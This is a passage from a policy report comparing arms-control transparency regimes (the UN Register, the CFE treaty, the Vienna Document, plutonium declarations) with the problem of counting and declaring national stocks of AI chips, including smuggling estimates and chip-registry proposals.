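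The share of UN members voting for the resolution had also fallen. In 1991, 150 of the UN's 166 members, or about 90 per cent, voted for the original resolution and two abstained. In 2025 it again received 150 votes, but these came from about 78 per cent of members, and 25 abstained. Since the vote was on the whole text, the abstentions cannot be read as objections to the paragraph on holdings and national procurement. Still, the abstentions and the scepticism about a wider scope that Russia had voiced at the UN that October suggest that a bolder text would have been harder to pass with no votes against.

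The states most likely to respond to the new wording are those that report their transfers, have little to hide and have treated reporting on holdings and procurement as optional. Norway and Finland were in roughly that position in the late 1990s. A stronger verb changes very little for China or India, which knew for three decades that the Assembly wanted this information and chose not to send it.

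## Agreements under which states do declare stocks

Russia has never declared its military holdings to the UN, but for years it told NATO governments how many tanks and combat aircraft it had west of the Ural mountains. It did so under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE treaty), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. It also exchanged data every year under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures among the 57 states of the OSCE. In 1997 Russia and China were among nine governments that agreed to publish their stocks of civil plutonium. Governments that withhold their totals from the UN therefore sometimes give similar figures elsewhere, and the terms on which they do so help show what they object to.

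### Tanks counted under a ceiling

The CFE treaty limited battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. According to the OSCE Yearbook (1997), the Western and Eastern groups of states had equal ceilings, and further rules set a binding maximum for each country.

Parties could not check compliance with the treaty's ceilings without knowing how many weapons each state held, so each party had to report its holdings to all the others. The treaty's *Annex on the Format for the Exchange of Information* required totals for each type of weapon, not just for each category. Under the accompanying *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, a party also had to set out the command structure of its land and air forces. This is far more than states are asked to report to the Register. However, the treaty set no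 limits on warships or missiles, the weapons that states are most guarded about in their UN returns.

Inspectors checked the figures. Governments used the yearly data to work out how many inspections each country had to accept, and Russia hosted roughly 50 a year, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) reports that Russia found the inspections too intrusive and tried to foil them when it could. But Russian officers could inspect NATO forces in return, and the treaty limited NATO's weapons too.

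The data went to governments, but some also reached the public. The UK Ministry of Defence's *CFE 2015* (2015) is one edition of an annual statistical release on the equipment that Britain and other countries held under the treaty.

### A yearly exchange without limits

The Vienna Document also dates from 1990, but it does not limit weapons. It is politically binding, meaning that governments have promised to comply but have not ratified a treaty. Zagorski (2024) uses the two agreements to show that states can exchange and verify military data either under a separate arrangement or as part of a treaty that restricts arms.

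The participants are supposed to exchange information on their armed forces, defence planning and military budgets by 15 December each year. Wezeman and colleagues note that the reports, which are not public, cover part of each state's procurement of major arms as well as its holdings. Other participants can check the data by visiting military units and inspecting particular areas.

Participation in the Vienna Document's annual data exchange has been much higher than in the Register. *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) cites an official from one participating state on who had sent data as of February 2023. Fifty states had sent their data for that year, and four more (Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine) had sent theirs late. Russia had refused, and Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years. So 54 of the 57 states, or 95 per cent, took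 part.

At least 39 states gave military data to the OSCE's other governments but declared no holdings to the UN Register for 2023. This minimum assumes that all 15 states that did declare holdings were OSCE members. A few of the 39, such as Liechtenstein and Monaco, have no army, but more than 30 do.

### How the European exchanges broke down

Russia suspended the CFE treaty in December 2007 and skipped the data exchange due that week. It blamed NATO countries for not ratifying an updated version of the treaty, while NATO members wanted Russia to withdraw its forces from separatist territories in Georgia and Moldova before they ratified it. Russia also cited American plans for bases in Bulgaria and Romania, according to SIPRI.

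Russia objected to the treaty's limits and to the way NATO had handled the treaty, and withholding data was one way to put pressure on the other side. Secrecy about its army does not seem to have been the main reason. At about the same time, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia volunteered a separate report on its forces to all the other OSCE states, including those it had just stopped sending treaty data.

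NATO's 22 treaty members chose not to respond in kind at first. The United States kept sending Russia data for about four years without getting any back. It stopped in November 2011, as VOA reported in *US to Stop Providing Russia Data Under CFE Treaty* (2011), though it still hoped Russia would return. Russia left the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Formally Quits Post-Cold War Arms Treaty With Europe* (2023). NATO called it "unsustainable" for its members to abide by the treaty while Russia did not, and those members suspended the treaty too.

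The Vienna exchange lasted about 15 years longer than Russia's part in the treaty, but trust in it had been weakening since at least 2014. When Russia first invaded Ukraine that year, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to invite OSCE observers, but they could not get into Crimea. In 2021, as Russian forces gathered near the border, Ukraine used the document to ask for an explanation. Russia refused, although it let Swiss inspectors into the Voronezh and Belgorod regions.

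In January 2022, weeks before the full-scale invasion, Russia stopped hosting inspections and the visits that verified its data, citing COVID-19. Given the timing, the pandemic was probably not the whole reason. That August its defence minister, Sergey Shoigu, said that where there is no trust, verification "actually becomes a source of intelligence information".

A year after halting the visits, Russia withheld the data as well, announcing this in a letter of 16 January 2023 (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE*, 2023). In the letter, Russia complained that the Czech Republic had suspended its commitments towards Russia and that Ukraine had said it would not take part that year. It argued that both countries would certainly get hold of any report it sent to the OSCE. Nikolay Kobrinets, a Russian foreign ministry official, told the news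 agency TASS that Ukraine's military might use the information.

This was a more convincing security reason than any Russia had given in 2007. Reporting would have given Ukraine an official account of Russia's army during the war, since Russia could not expect to keep the report from Ukraine when it had 56 other recipients. But Ukraine faced a similar danger and, according to Rosa Hernández's official, eventually sent its data, though perhaps not to Russia.

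Russia did not renounce the Vienna Document, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, but it kept withdrawing from related transparency arrangements. Effective June 2023, it ended an agreement with Finland that allowed each country one extra visit a year to the other's forces, as the Finnish foreign ministry announced in *Russia terminates bilateral agreement between Finland and Russia on military evaluation visits* (2023). It also stopped providing the notifications and data on its long-range nuclear weapons that the New START treaty required, so the US State Department could not give Russian totals in its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).

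There is no public sign that Russia has rejoined the Vienna Document's information exchange. The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) has sections on Russia, Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan in its chapter on the document. The participants are meant to reissue the document every five years, but the current version dates from 2011.

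### A binding convention with no public reports

The record of the Inter-American transparency convention suggests that legal obligation is not enough to make states report. The convention, a ratified treaty adopted in 1999, requires states to report the arms they acquire, whether produced at home or imported, and to report imports and exports annually. But the public record of acquisition reports ends in 2015, although Wezeman and colleagues note that some activities connected with the convention were still taking place in 2018.

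Parties may have notified each other privately, but Wezeman and colleagues describe only the OSCE's exchange as currently active. Limited membership is a further weakness. In 2020 the 17 parties made up about half of the 35 members of the Organization of American States, and the United States, by far the region's largest military spender, had signed but never ratified. A Latin American government that reported every purchase would have learned nothing in return about the US military.

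The convention does not cover holdings. A party that complied fully would disclose each new tank but not how many it already had. This should make the convention easier to accept than a declaration of stocks, which makes the lack of reports more striking.

### Civil plutonium, declared in public

Reactor operators can use plutonium separated from spent fuel to make new fuel, and governments can use it to make bombs. AI chips also have both civil and military uses, which makes this plutonium the nearest precedent for declaring them. In late 1997 Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States each sent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material, a note adopting the same plutonium guidelines. The IAEA reproduced the guidelines in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998),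 better known as INFCIRC/549.

The guidelines are not a treaty. Each government describes them as its own policy and hopes that others will adopt similar ones. They ask for three kinds of publication:

- an occasional statement of national plans for nuclear power and for managing plutonium
- a yearly statement of unirradiated plutonium, meaning separated plutonium and fuel made from it that has not yet been in use in a reactor
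- a yearly estimate of the plutonium still inside spent civil fuel

The second statement matters more because it covers the plutonium that is easiest to turn into a weapon. A government rounds its figures to the nearest 100 kilograms and divides them among stores at reprocessing plants, material in manufacture, finished fuel and plutonium held elsewhere. It separately lists foreign-owned plutonium and its own plutonium in other countries. It does not have to name the sites.

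These figures exclude plutonium in a weapons programme until the government designates it as no longer needed for defence. China and Russia were more cautious than the others, and said they would report such material only after transferring it to peaceful uses. China also promised only the first two statements, not the estimate for spent fuel. The other seven governments wrote in their notes that they thought highly enriched uranium, the other main bomb material, should have similar guidelines, but China and Russia did not include this sentence in theirs.

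The table shows declared stocks at the end of 2024, taken from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

| State | Civil plutonium declared, tonnes | Details |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 140.9 | 24.1 tonnes belong to other countries |
| France | 113.7 | 14.45 tonnes belong to other countries |
| Russia | 66.1 | Up from 64.9 a year earlier |
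| United States | 49.4 | Most of it probably in weapon components |
| Japan | 8.6 | Owns a further 35.8 tonnes abroad |
| Belgium, Germany, Switzerland | Under 0.05 each | Germany declared none for the fifth year running |
| China | No declaration | Last figure 40.9 kilograms, for the end of 2016 |

Other governments can partly check these declarations against each other, which the Register's holdings form does not allow. About four-fifths of Japan's plutonium is in Britain and France. Japan declares 21.7 tonnes in Britain, which must fit within the 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium that Britain declares. It declares another 14.1 tonnes in France, which must fit within France's 14.45 tonnes. The check is loose because the declarations of foreign plutonium do not name the owners, but a large false claim by Japan would show up.

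The guidelines provide for no international inspections, but the IAEA or Euratom, the European nuclear agency, separately monitors about 146 of the 379 tonnes, or 39 per cent. The rest is covered by various promises not to use it for weapons. States therefore declare their plutonium even though more than half of it, like the tanks reported to the Register, is not internationally inspected.

States have mostly kept reporting. The United States skipped its report for 2023 but filed one for 2024 that supplied some of the missing figures. Britain submitted its report for 2023 in September 2024, but the IAEA did not put it online until June 2025, according to an update to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025). In March 2025, SIPRI had listed the British report as missing.

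A government can also keep reporting but give less detail. Matsukubo complains in *Reference Material* that Japan used to break down its plutonium by facility and process, but has combined the stocks of its two main holders since its release for the end of 2022. Japan still reports the national total. The Japanese nuclear industry body JAIF says in *Japan's Plutonium Holdings Remain Unchanged at 44.4 Tonnes* (2026) that this total was unchanged at 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025.

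### Why China stopped

China last declared its plutonium stocks on 18 September 2017, with figures for 31 December 2016 (IAEA, *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium*, 2017). This is why some accounts say China stopped reporting in 2016 and others say 2017. By March 2026 it had missed eight reports in a row, too many to be explained by an administrative delay.

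China has given no public explanation. In 2021, Al Jazeera asked China's atomic energy authority, foreign ministry, energy administration and industry ministry for one, but none of them answered (*Concerns grow over China nuclear reactors shrouded in mystery*). Outsiders have had to infer the reason from the timing. In 2017, China began building the first of two CFR-600 reactors, which can breed plutonium. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, says China also started work on two plants for extracting plutonium from spent fuel during the same period.

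The physicist Frank von Hippel told Al Jazeera he worried that the reactors might have a dual purpose. A paper he co-wrote estimated that their plutonium could supply 1,270 nuclear weapons by 2030. Pavel Podvig of UNIDIR, quoted in The Japan Times (2023), thought the programme could well be purely civilian, but the end of reporting made him nervous. *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2026) points out that the use of Russian fuel and technology rules out military use of the material the reactors produce. But China has since completed its own plant for making plutonium fuel, and it apparently began trial operation of the second reactor in autumn 2026 without announcing it.

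Unless its earlier figures were false, China can't have stopped declaring its civil plutonium in order to hide a large stock. It had declared 13.8 kilograms for 2010, its first separated civil plutonium, and 40.9 kilograms for 2016. Zhang elsewhere equates 640 kilograms with about 80 bombs, or eight kilograms each, so China's last declared stock would have been enough for five. China's silence has concealed the growth since then. The most likely explanation, inferred from the dates, is that China was willing to publish the figure while it was tiny, and stopped when it expected rivals to start learning something from it. This fits the facts better than the main alternative, which is that the American withdrawal from a missile defence treaty in 2002 destroyed Chinese interest in arms control, as Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Al Jazeera. The withdrawal may have had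 that effect, but China went on declaring its plutonium for another 15 years.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) argues that transparency about nuclear weapons must be voluntary and suit each country's security situation, and that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability". The passage does not cover civil plutonium, but a government that reasons this way about warheads would probably reason the same way about material that could be made into them.

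China has also seen that declaring plutonium can expose a state to criticism, because it has used Japan's declarations against Japan. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs accuses Japan of stockpiling plutonium "far beyond civilian needs", while publishing no figure for China. Japan had already drawn Chinese concern by leaving about 640 kilograms out of its reports in 2012 and 2013. Japanese officials called this an honest misreading of the rules, since the plutonium was in unused fuel inside an offline reactor. Japan has continued to declare its plutonium despite the criticism.

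### Comparing the terms

| Arrangement | Audience | Reciprocal | Inspected | Legal force | Latest known participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register, holdings | Public | No | No | Voluntary | 15 of 193 UN members for 2023 |
| CFE treaty | Other parties | Yes | Yes | Treaty | Russia left in 2023, NATO members suspended it |
| Vienna Document | OSCE governments | Yes | Yes | Political promise | 54 of 57 for 2023, without Russia |
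| Inter-American convention | Other parties | Yes, but without the US | No | Treaty | No public acquisition reports after 2015, as of 2020 |
| Plutonium guidelines | Public | No | Only part of the stock, under other agreements | Voluntary | 8 of 9 for 2024, without China |

Legal force seems to matter least. The Vienna Document had 95 per cent participation although it is only a political commitment, while the Inter-American convention, a treaty, has achieved little. The CFE treaty also did not stop Russia from withholding its data.

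The other conditions are harder to separate, because the two European agreements combined a limited audience, reciprocity and inspection. Most OSCE states are also allies or friends with competent defence ministries, so they might have reported well under almost any rules. Comparing how one government reported under different terms is more useful. Russia never declared its holdings to the UN, declared them under the CFE treaty until 2007, stayed in the Vienna exchange until the report due in December 2022, and still publishes its civil plutonium stocks.

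Russia's behaviour after 2007 suggests that it was willing to declare its weapons even without limits on NATO's. It had given up the treaty's ceilings and its roughly 50 inspections a year, but it stayed in an exchange that offered only other countries' data and some visits. That was apparently enough for Russia to keep declaring holdings it would not publish.

A closed exchange also lets governments withhold their data from a state that stops reporting. In 2011 the United States could stop sending its data to Russia and still share it with the other participants. Governments can't do this with a public register, because every state can read it. China can read Japan's plutonium figures and India can read Germany's tank totals whether or not they publish their own, so neither loses any information by not reporting.

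The plutonium declarations show that states will publish a stock without reciprocity or full inspection if the figure reveals little. Russia still declares its civil plutonium while at war with Ukraine, long after it stopped sharing data on its army. Knowing that Russia holds 66 tonnes of civil plutonium would not help Ukraine on the battlefield, and Russia has little reason to hide the figure from the United States because it already has a large nuclear arsenal. China has a smaller arsenal and is enlarging it, so its civil plutonium figure could reveal how fast that arsenal might grow. Bad relations ended the exchanges of data that mattered to the dispute, but the plutonium declarations have mostly continued.

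### What states told their rivals

Russia declared its holdings by type to NATO governments, the rivals it worried about most, and inspectors could check them. National security therefore does not always stop a state from declaring its stocks. The 30 or more other OSCE states that exchanged data without filling in the UN form are weaker evidence of this. Some may have objected to publication, but others probably just skipped a form that the UN had only invited them to complete.

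Russia did withhold a good deal. The CFE figures left out ships, missiles and its forces east of the Urals, whereas the Register covers everything its armed forces hold. NATO therefore never received the full totals that the UN wanted, and China and Japan, which were not parties to the treaty, were not entitled to any of the figures. NATO could also already count the tanks and aircraft in Europe fairly well by satellite, so Russia gave away less by declaring them.

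So Russia was protecting both the information and its control over who received it. That control was never complete, as the British statistics show, and it mattered much more once one of the recipients was at war with Russia. A secretive state may declare more in a private exchange than it would in public, but it is likely to withdraw when its neighbours most need the figures.

All four arrangements also began between 1990 and 1999, when relations among the major powers were unusually good. They show that rivals can keep an exchange going for years after relations start to deteriorate, but none of them was started by hostile states.

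## What a national stock of AI compute is, and what chip transfers miss

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for training and running AI models. A country's compute stock is the accelerators it has at a given date, which can be counted by territory or by ownership. A territorial count covers all accelerators installed in the country, including foreign-owned ones, while an ownership count covers all those that its government and companies control, including those abroad. The two counts can differ widely because companies own most of the world's accelerators and often install them abroad. For tanks, the counts are nearly the same, because armies own their tanks and keep most of them at home.

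### Territory, ownership and use

The same split between where companies have their headquarters and where they produce and operate runs through the whole AI industry. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link Swiss companies to nine positions in the supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position for its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its activity is enough to show that the government controls the activity.

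Because of cloud computing, chips can also be counted a third way, by who uses them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns most of the chips it uses. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the American research group Epoch AI, therefore attributes Anthropic's computing power mainly to Amazon and Google, which rent it out.

The three counts can place the same chips in three different countries' stocks. A large cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor involves Oracle, an American cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them all, they count toward Malaysia's stock by territory, the United States' by ownership and China's by use.

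A register of transfers could miss such a cluster. Under the UN Register's rules, a transfer normally requires a change of owner, so an American company that ships its own chips to its own Malaysian data centre has not made a transfer. Customs officers would record an import, but they would not see who rents the chips afterwards. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, without moving any chips to China.

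The United States probably has a larger share of the world's AI compute when counted by ownership than by location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The ownership figure covers only five companies, and adding xAI alone, which had roughly 3 per cent of the world total at the time, would take the American share past 72 per cent.

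### Converting chips into computing power

A count of the AI chips in a country may be as uninformative as the eight unnamed warships in the American return for 2017. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI, by the H100's rate, then multiply the result by the number of chips. The table shows part of this calculation from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

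| Chip | Number China legally bought or made | H100-equivalents | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |

China bought about 13 H20s for every H800, yet the H20s provided less than twice as much computing power.

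H100-equivalents measure chips' rated arithmetic speed and ignore memory, which matters a great deal when a trained model is answering users. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 for that work, although it counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. A country could therefore declare its H100-equivalents correctly and still understate how fast its capacity to run agents was growing.

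### Military, smuggled, stored and retired chips

Counting only what the armed forces possess, as the Register does for weapons, would exclude nearly all AI chips, because companies own most of them. Yet the same hardware serves civilian and military users. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) lists military planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and autonomous weapons among the uses that worry American officials. An army could begin any of these on rented chips. A useful definition of a national stock therefore has to include civilian hardware, as the plutonium guidelines include civil plutonium.

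A national stock of AI compute is harder for a government to count than tanks, because no ministry automatically knows how many accelerators private companies have installed or which customers use them. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, none would say.

Smuggled chips belong in a territorial count because they work whether or not their export was legal. The exporting government will have no record of them, or a false one, but the importing government may know more. American law forbids the export, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling the chips inside China is legal. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026), a study for the American research organisation C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace the smuggling routes, which include purchases by universities.

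A count of installed accelerators leaves out chips in storage, whereas a count of an army's tanks includes those in depots. According to Crawford, Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 performs 8-bit arithmetic at the same rate as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equal about a third of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates was already in China.

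Counting retired chips makes a fairly small difference. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that had burnt out, so its total is somewhat too high. But if every A100 that China legally bought had failed, the total would fall by only about 2 per cent, because newer chips are more powerful and far more numerous.

### What a transfer register would record

Two hypothetical countries, State C and State D, each start the year with 200,000 accelerators and end it with 700,000. State C imports some of its new chips and makes the rest, while State D makes all of its own. Neither exports any.

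| Accelerators | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Imports | +300,000 | 0 |
| Made at home | +250,000 | +550,000 |
| Retired | −50,000 | −50,000 |
| Stock on 31 December | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Shown by a transfer register | 300,000 | 0 |

A perfect transfer register would show 300,000 chips arriving in State C, or 43 per cent of its stock at the end of the year. It would show nothing for State D, so a reader could not tell D from a country with no AI chips.

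The gap can be quite different when measured in computing power. Suppose each chip that State C imports is worth 2.5 H100s, roughly the rating of Nvidia's B200, and each chip it makes is worth a third of an H100. The imports then add 750,000 H100-equivalents and home production adds about 83,000. The register would have recorded 55 per cent of State C's new chips but 90 per cent of its new computing power. It would still have recorded none of State D's new computing power.

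Old stocks of AI chips also lose importance faster than old stocks of weapons. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's sales make up 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold, and the latest three years' sales 94 per cent. So if governments began reporting imports and home production now, their reports would cover nearly the whole world stock within three years, even if nobody declared their existing stock. The same reporting revealed far less in the earlier example of combat aircraft, because the producer had already built most of its fleet.

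This weakens the case for declaring stocks and strengthens the case for reporting home production, but only while the growth continues. If governments agreed to slow the build-up of compute, older chips would again make up much of the total, so declaring stocks would matter more while governments were trying to keep to a limit.

### Where the chips come from

American companies design most of the world's accelerators. Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from five companies, of which Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are American and Huawei is Chinese. But the American companies rely mainly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their chips. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, but the new American factories still depend on a global supply chain, according to Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US*.

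The United States is therefore a large importer of AI chips, including chips its own companies designed. A register of AI chip transfers based on customs data would show most of the compute that the United States, the biggest holder, was adding, whereas the UN Register shows little of what the big arms producers acquire. The chip register would show less as production in Arizona grows. It would also need a rule for parts, since one country may make a chip, another may package it, and a third may build it into a server. Without such a rule, the same chip could appear three times or not at all, like the aircraft that India assembled from Russian kits.

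China is closer to State D. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more than half of China's AI chip market had gone to domestic companies, including Huawei, Alibaba's chip business T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon. Their output is small on a world scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

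The transfer data for China have a large gap partly because so few chips enter legally. Washington restricted sales of the H20 chip in April 2025 and relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of it. Each restriction gives Chinese buyers more reason to use domestic or smuggled chips, and a register that relied on exporters' reports would miss both.

### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk added up four sources of compute. The figures are in H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk is 90 per cent confident that each true value lies within its range.

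| Source | Central estimate | Range | In exporters' reports of transfers to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Yes |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | No |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | No |
| Used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | No |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The first three rows give a territorial stock of about 1.8 million. A complete record of legal transfers would cover a quarter of it. Across the full range of the smuggling estimate, with the other figures held fixed, that share would vary between 17 and 30 per cent. If the stock also includes the compute that Chinese companies use abroad, legal transfers account for only 16 per cent.

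The four estimates vary in reliability. ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal imports, because the sellers are public companies whose filings help show what China bought. Chinese chip companies' own reports support most of the third row, although their chips may not perform as well as advertised. For smuggling and remote use, ChinaTalk ran simulations that drew thousands of random values for each unknown quantity. It raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single criminal case, in which American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips worth about $2.5 billion.

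In a companion study, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the compute that China's AI models would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk found this encouraging, and it is some reassurance, but the ranges are so wide that the two central estimates could easily agree by luck.

Epoch AI puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It made two estimates, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side. For the first, researchers collected indictments and news reports covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted cases that might be false or unsuccessful, and scaled up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each and added an allowance for chips that bypassed dealers, which gave about 700,000. The weakest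 input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows what a count of stocks can add to a record of transfers. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Import records alone would not have revealed this gap. Nobody has established where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none reached China.

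Comparing two countries' transfer records can also expose a gap. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling is a plausible explanation here, unlike for most mismatches in the UN Register, because an exporter evading American controls has a reason to hide the destination and the Chinese buyer does not.

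China's government also publishes its own totals. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure of 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. One PFLOPS is a million billion operations per second. A vice minister announced 1.88 million for the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) reported from an industry exhibition that the total was 2.4 million by the end of June.

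A government that leaves the UN form for its tanks blank has thus announced its AI computing capacity three times in a year. It did not specify the numerical precision, however. An H100 is rated at about one PFLOPS for 16-bit operations and two for 8-bit, so the figure for the end of 2025 would equal about 1.6 million H100s at 16-bit precision or 800,000 at 8-bit. The 16-bit total is much closer to ChinaTalk's territorial estimate of 1.8 million, but that does not prove it is correct.

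Counting data centres gives a less complete picture than estimates built from sales and customs records, which include chips in small or unknown buildings. Epoch AI's list of large sites covers only a minority of the world's AI compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on verified systems, treat the Chinese figures in that data as a lower bound because so much of the country's infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI's customs-based work gives China about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022, including chips it makes itself. ChinaTalk's territorial figure is about 9 per cent of a world total of 20 million, so the two estimates roughly agree for chips on Chinese soil.

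### What a rival could learn from the total

A reliable stock figure would show the most training, research and everyday AI work a country could do on its own chips. Successive figures would show how fast that maximum was rising and whether export controls were slowing it. ChinaTalk argues that, without a credible number, American judgements about the controls are based on hunches.

The total would not show how the chips are arranged. Training a large model usually requires many chips linked closely together, so 700,000 accelerators scattered across hundreds of buildings cannot do what the same number can do in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A rival would learn more about China's capacity for very large training runs from that comparison than from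 a national total.

A total also would not show what the chips are used for. A company can switch them between training new models, running experiments and serving customers without buying or moving any. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats compute allocation as a separate measurement and gives Anthropic's own figures.

Compute is also only a rough guide to how capable a country's AI is. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress (better methods of building and training models) has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the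 models' training compute.

Training such a model takes only a small part of a national stock. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 100,000 of them would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If the 700,000 chips in State C or D were all H100s and worked together, they could finish in about four days. Knowing that a country has 700,000 chips rather than 300,000 therefore helps little in judging whether it can train one such model. The country may still lack the methods, which cannot be inferred from a chip count.

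Yet Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use chips. A country with twice the compute can test more ideas at once and run more AI agents to help with the testing. The stock is therefore a better guide to how fast a country might advance than to how good its models are today, which a rival can often judge by using them.

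## Which reasons for secrecy apply to AI compute declarations

As of December 2026, no government declares its stock of AI chips to other governments, and no agreement provides for such declarations. China's announcements of its total computing capacity come closest, but no other state has promised figures in return. Researchers have proposed registries of AI chips since at least 2023. Separately, the European Union and the United States have started collecting information on data centres, mainly because of the centres' electricity use.

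### Proposals for a chip registry

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out how governments might check each other's compliance with rules on training large AI models. They would need a directory of who owns each chip. A group of governments would count chips at the factories, then track each one through packaging to its buyer. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023. Whoever last held a missing chip would have to account for it, and inspectors would test the directory by examining randomly chosen chips.

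Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical treaty whose parties would first declare to an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifiers of their most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make such chips.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise want countries to report the data centres that house AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry up to date. They think a registry of owners and locations is technically feasible within a year. But they expect difficulty with the millions of chips already in use, which nobody has tracked centrally, and with governments that do not want foreign inspectors.

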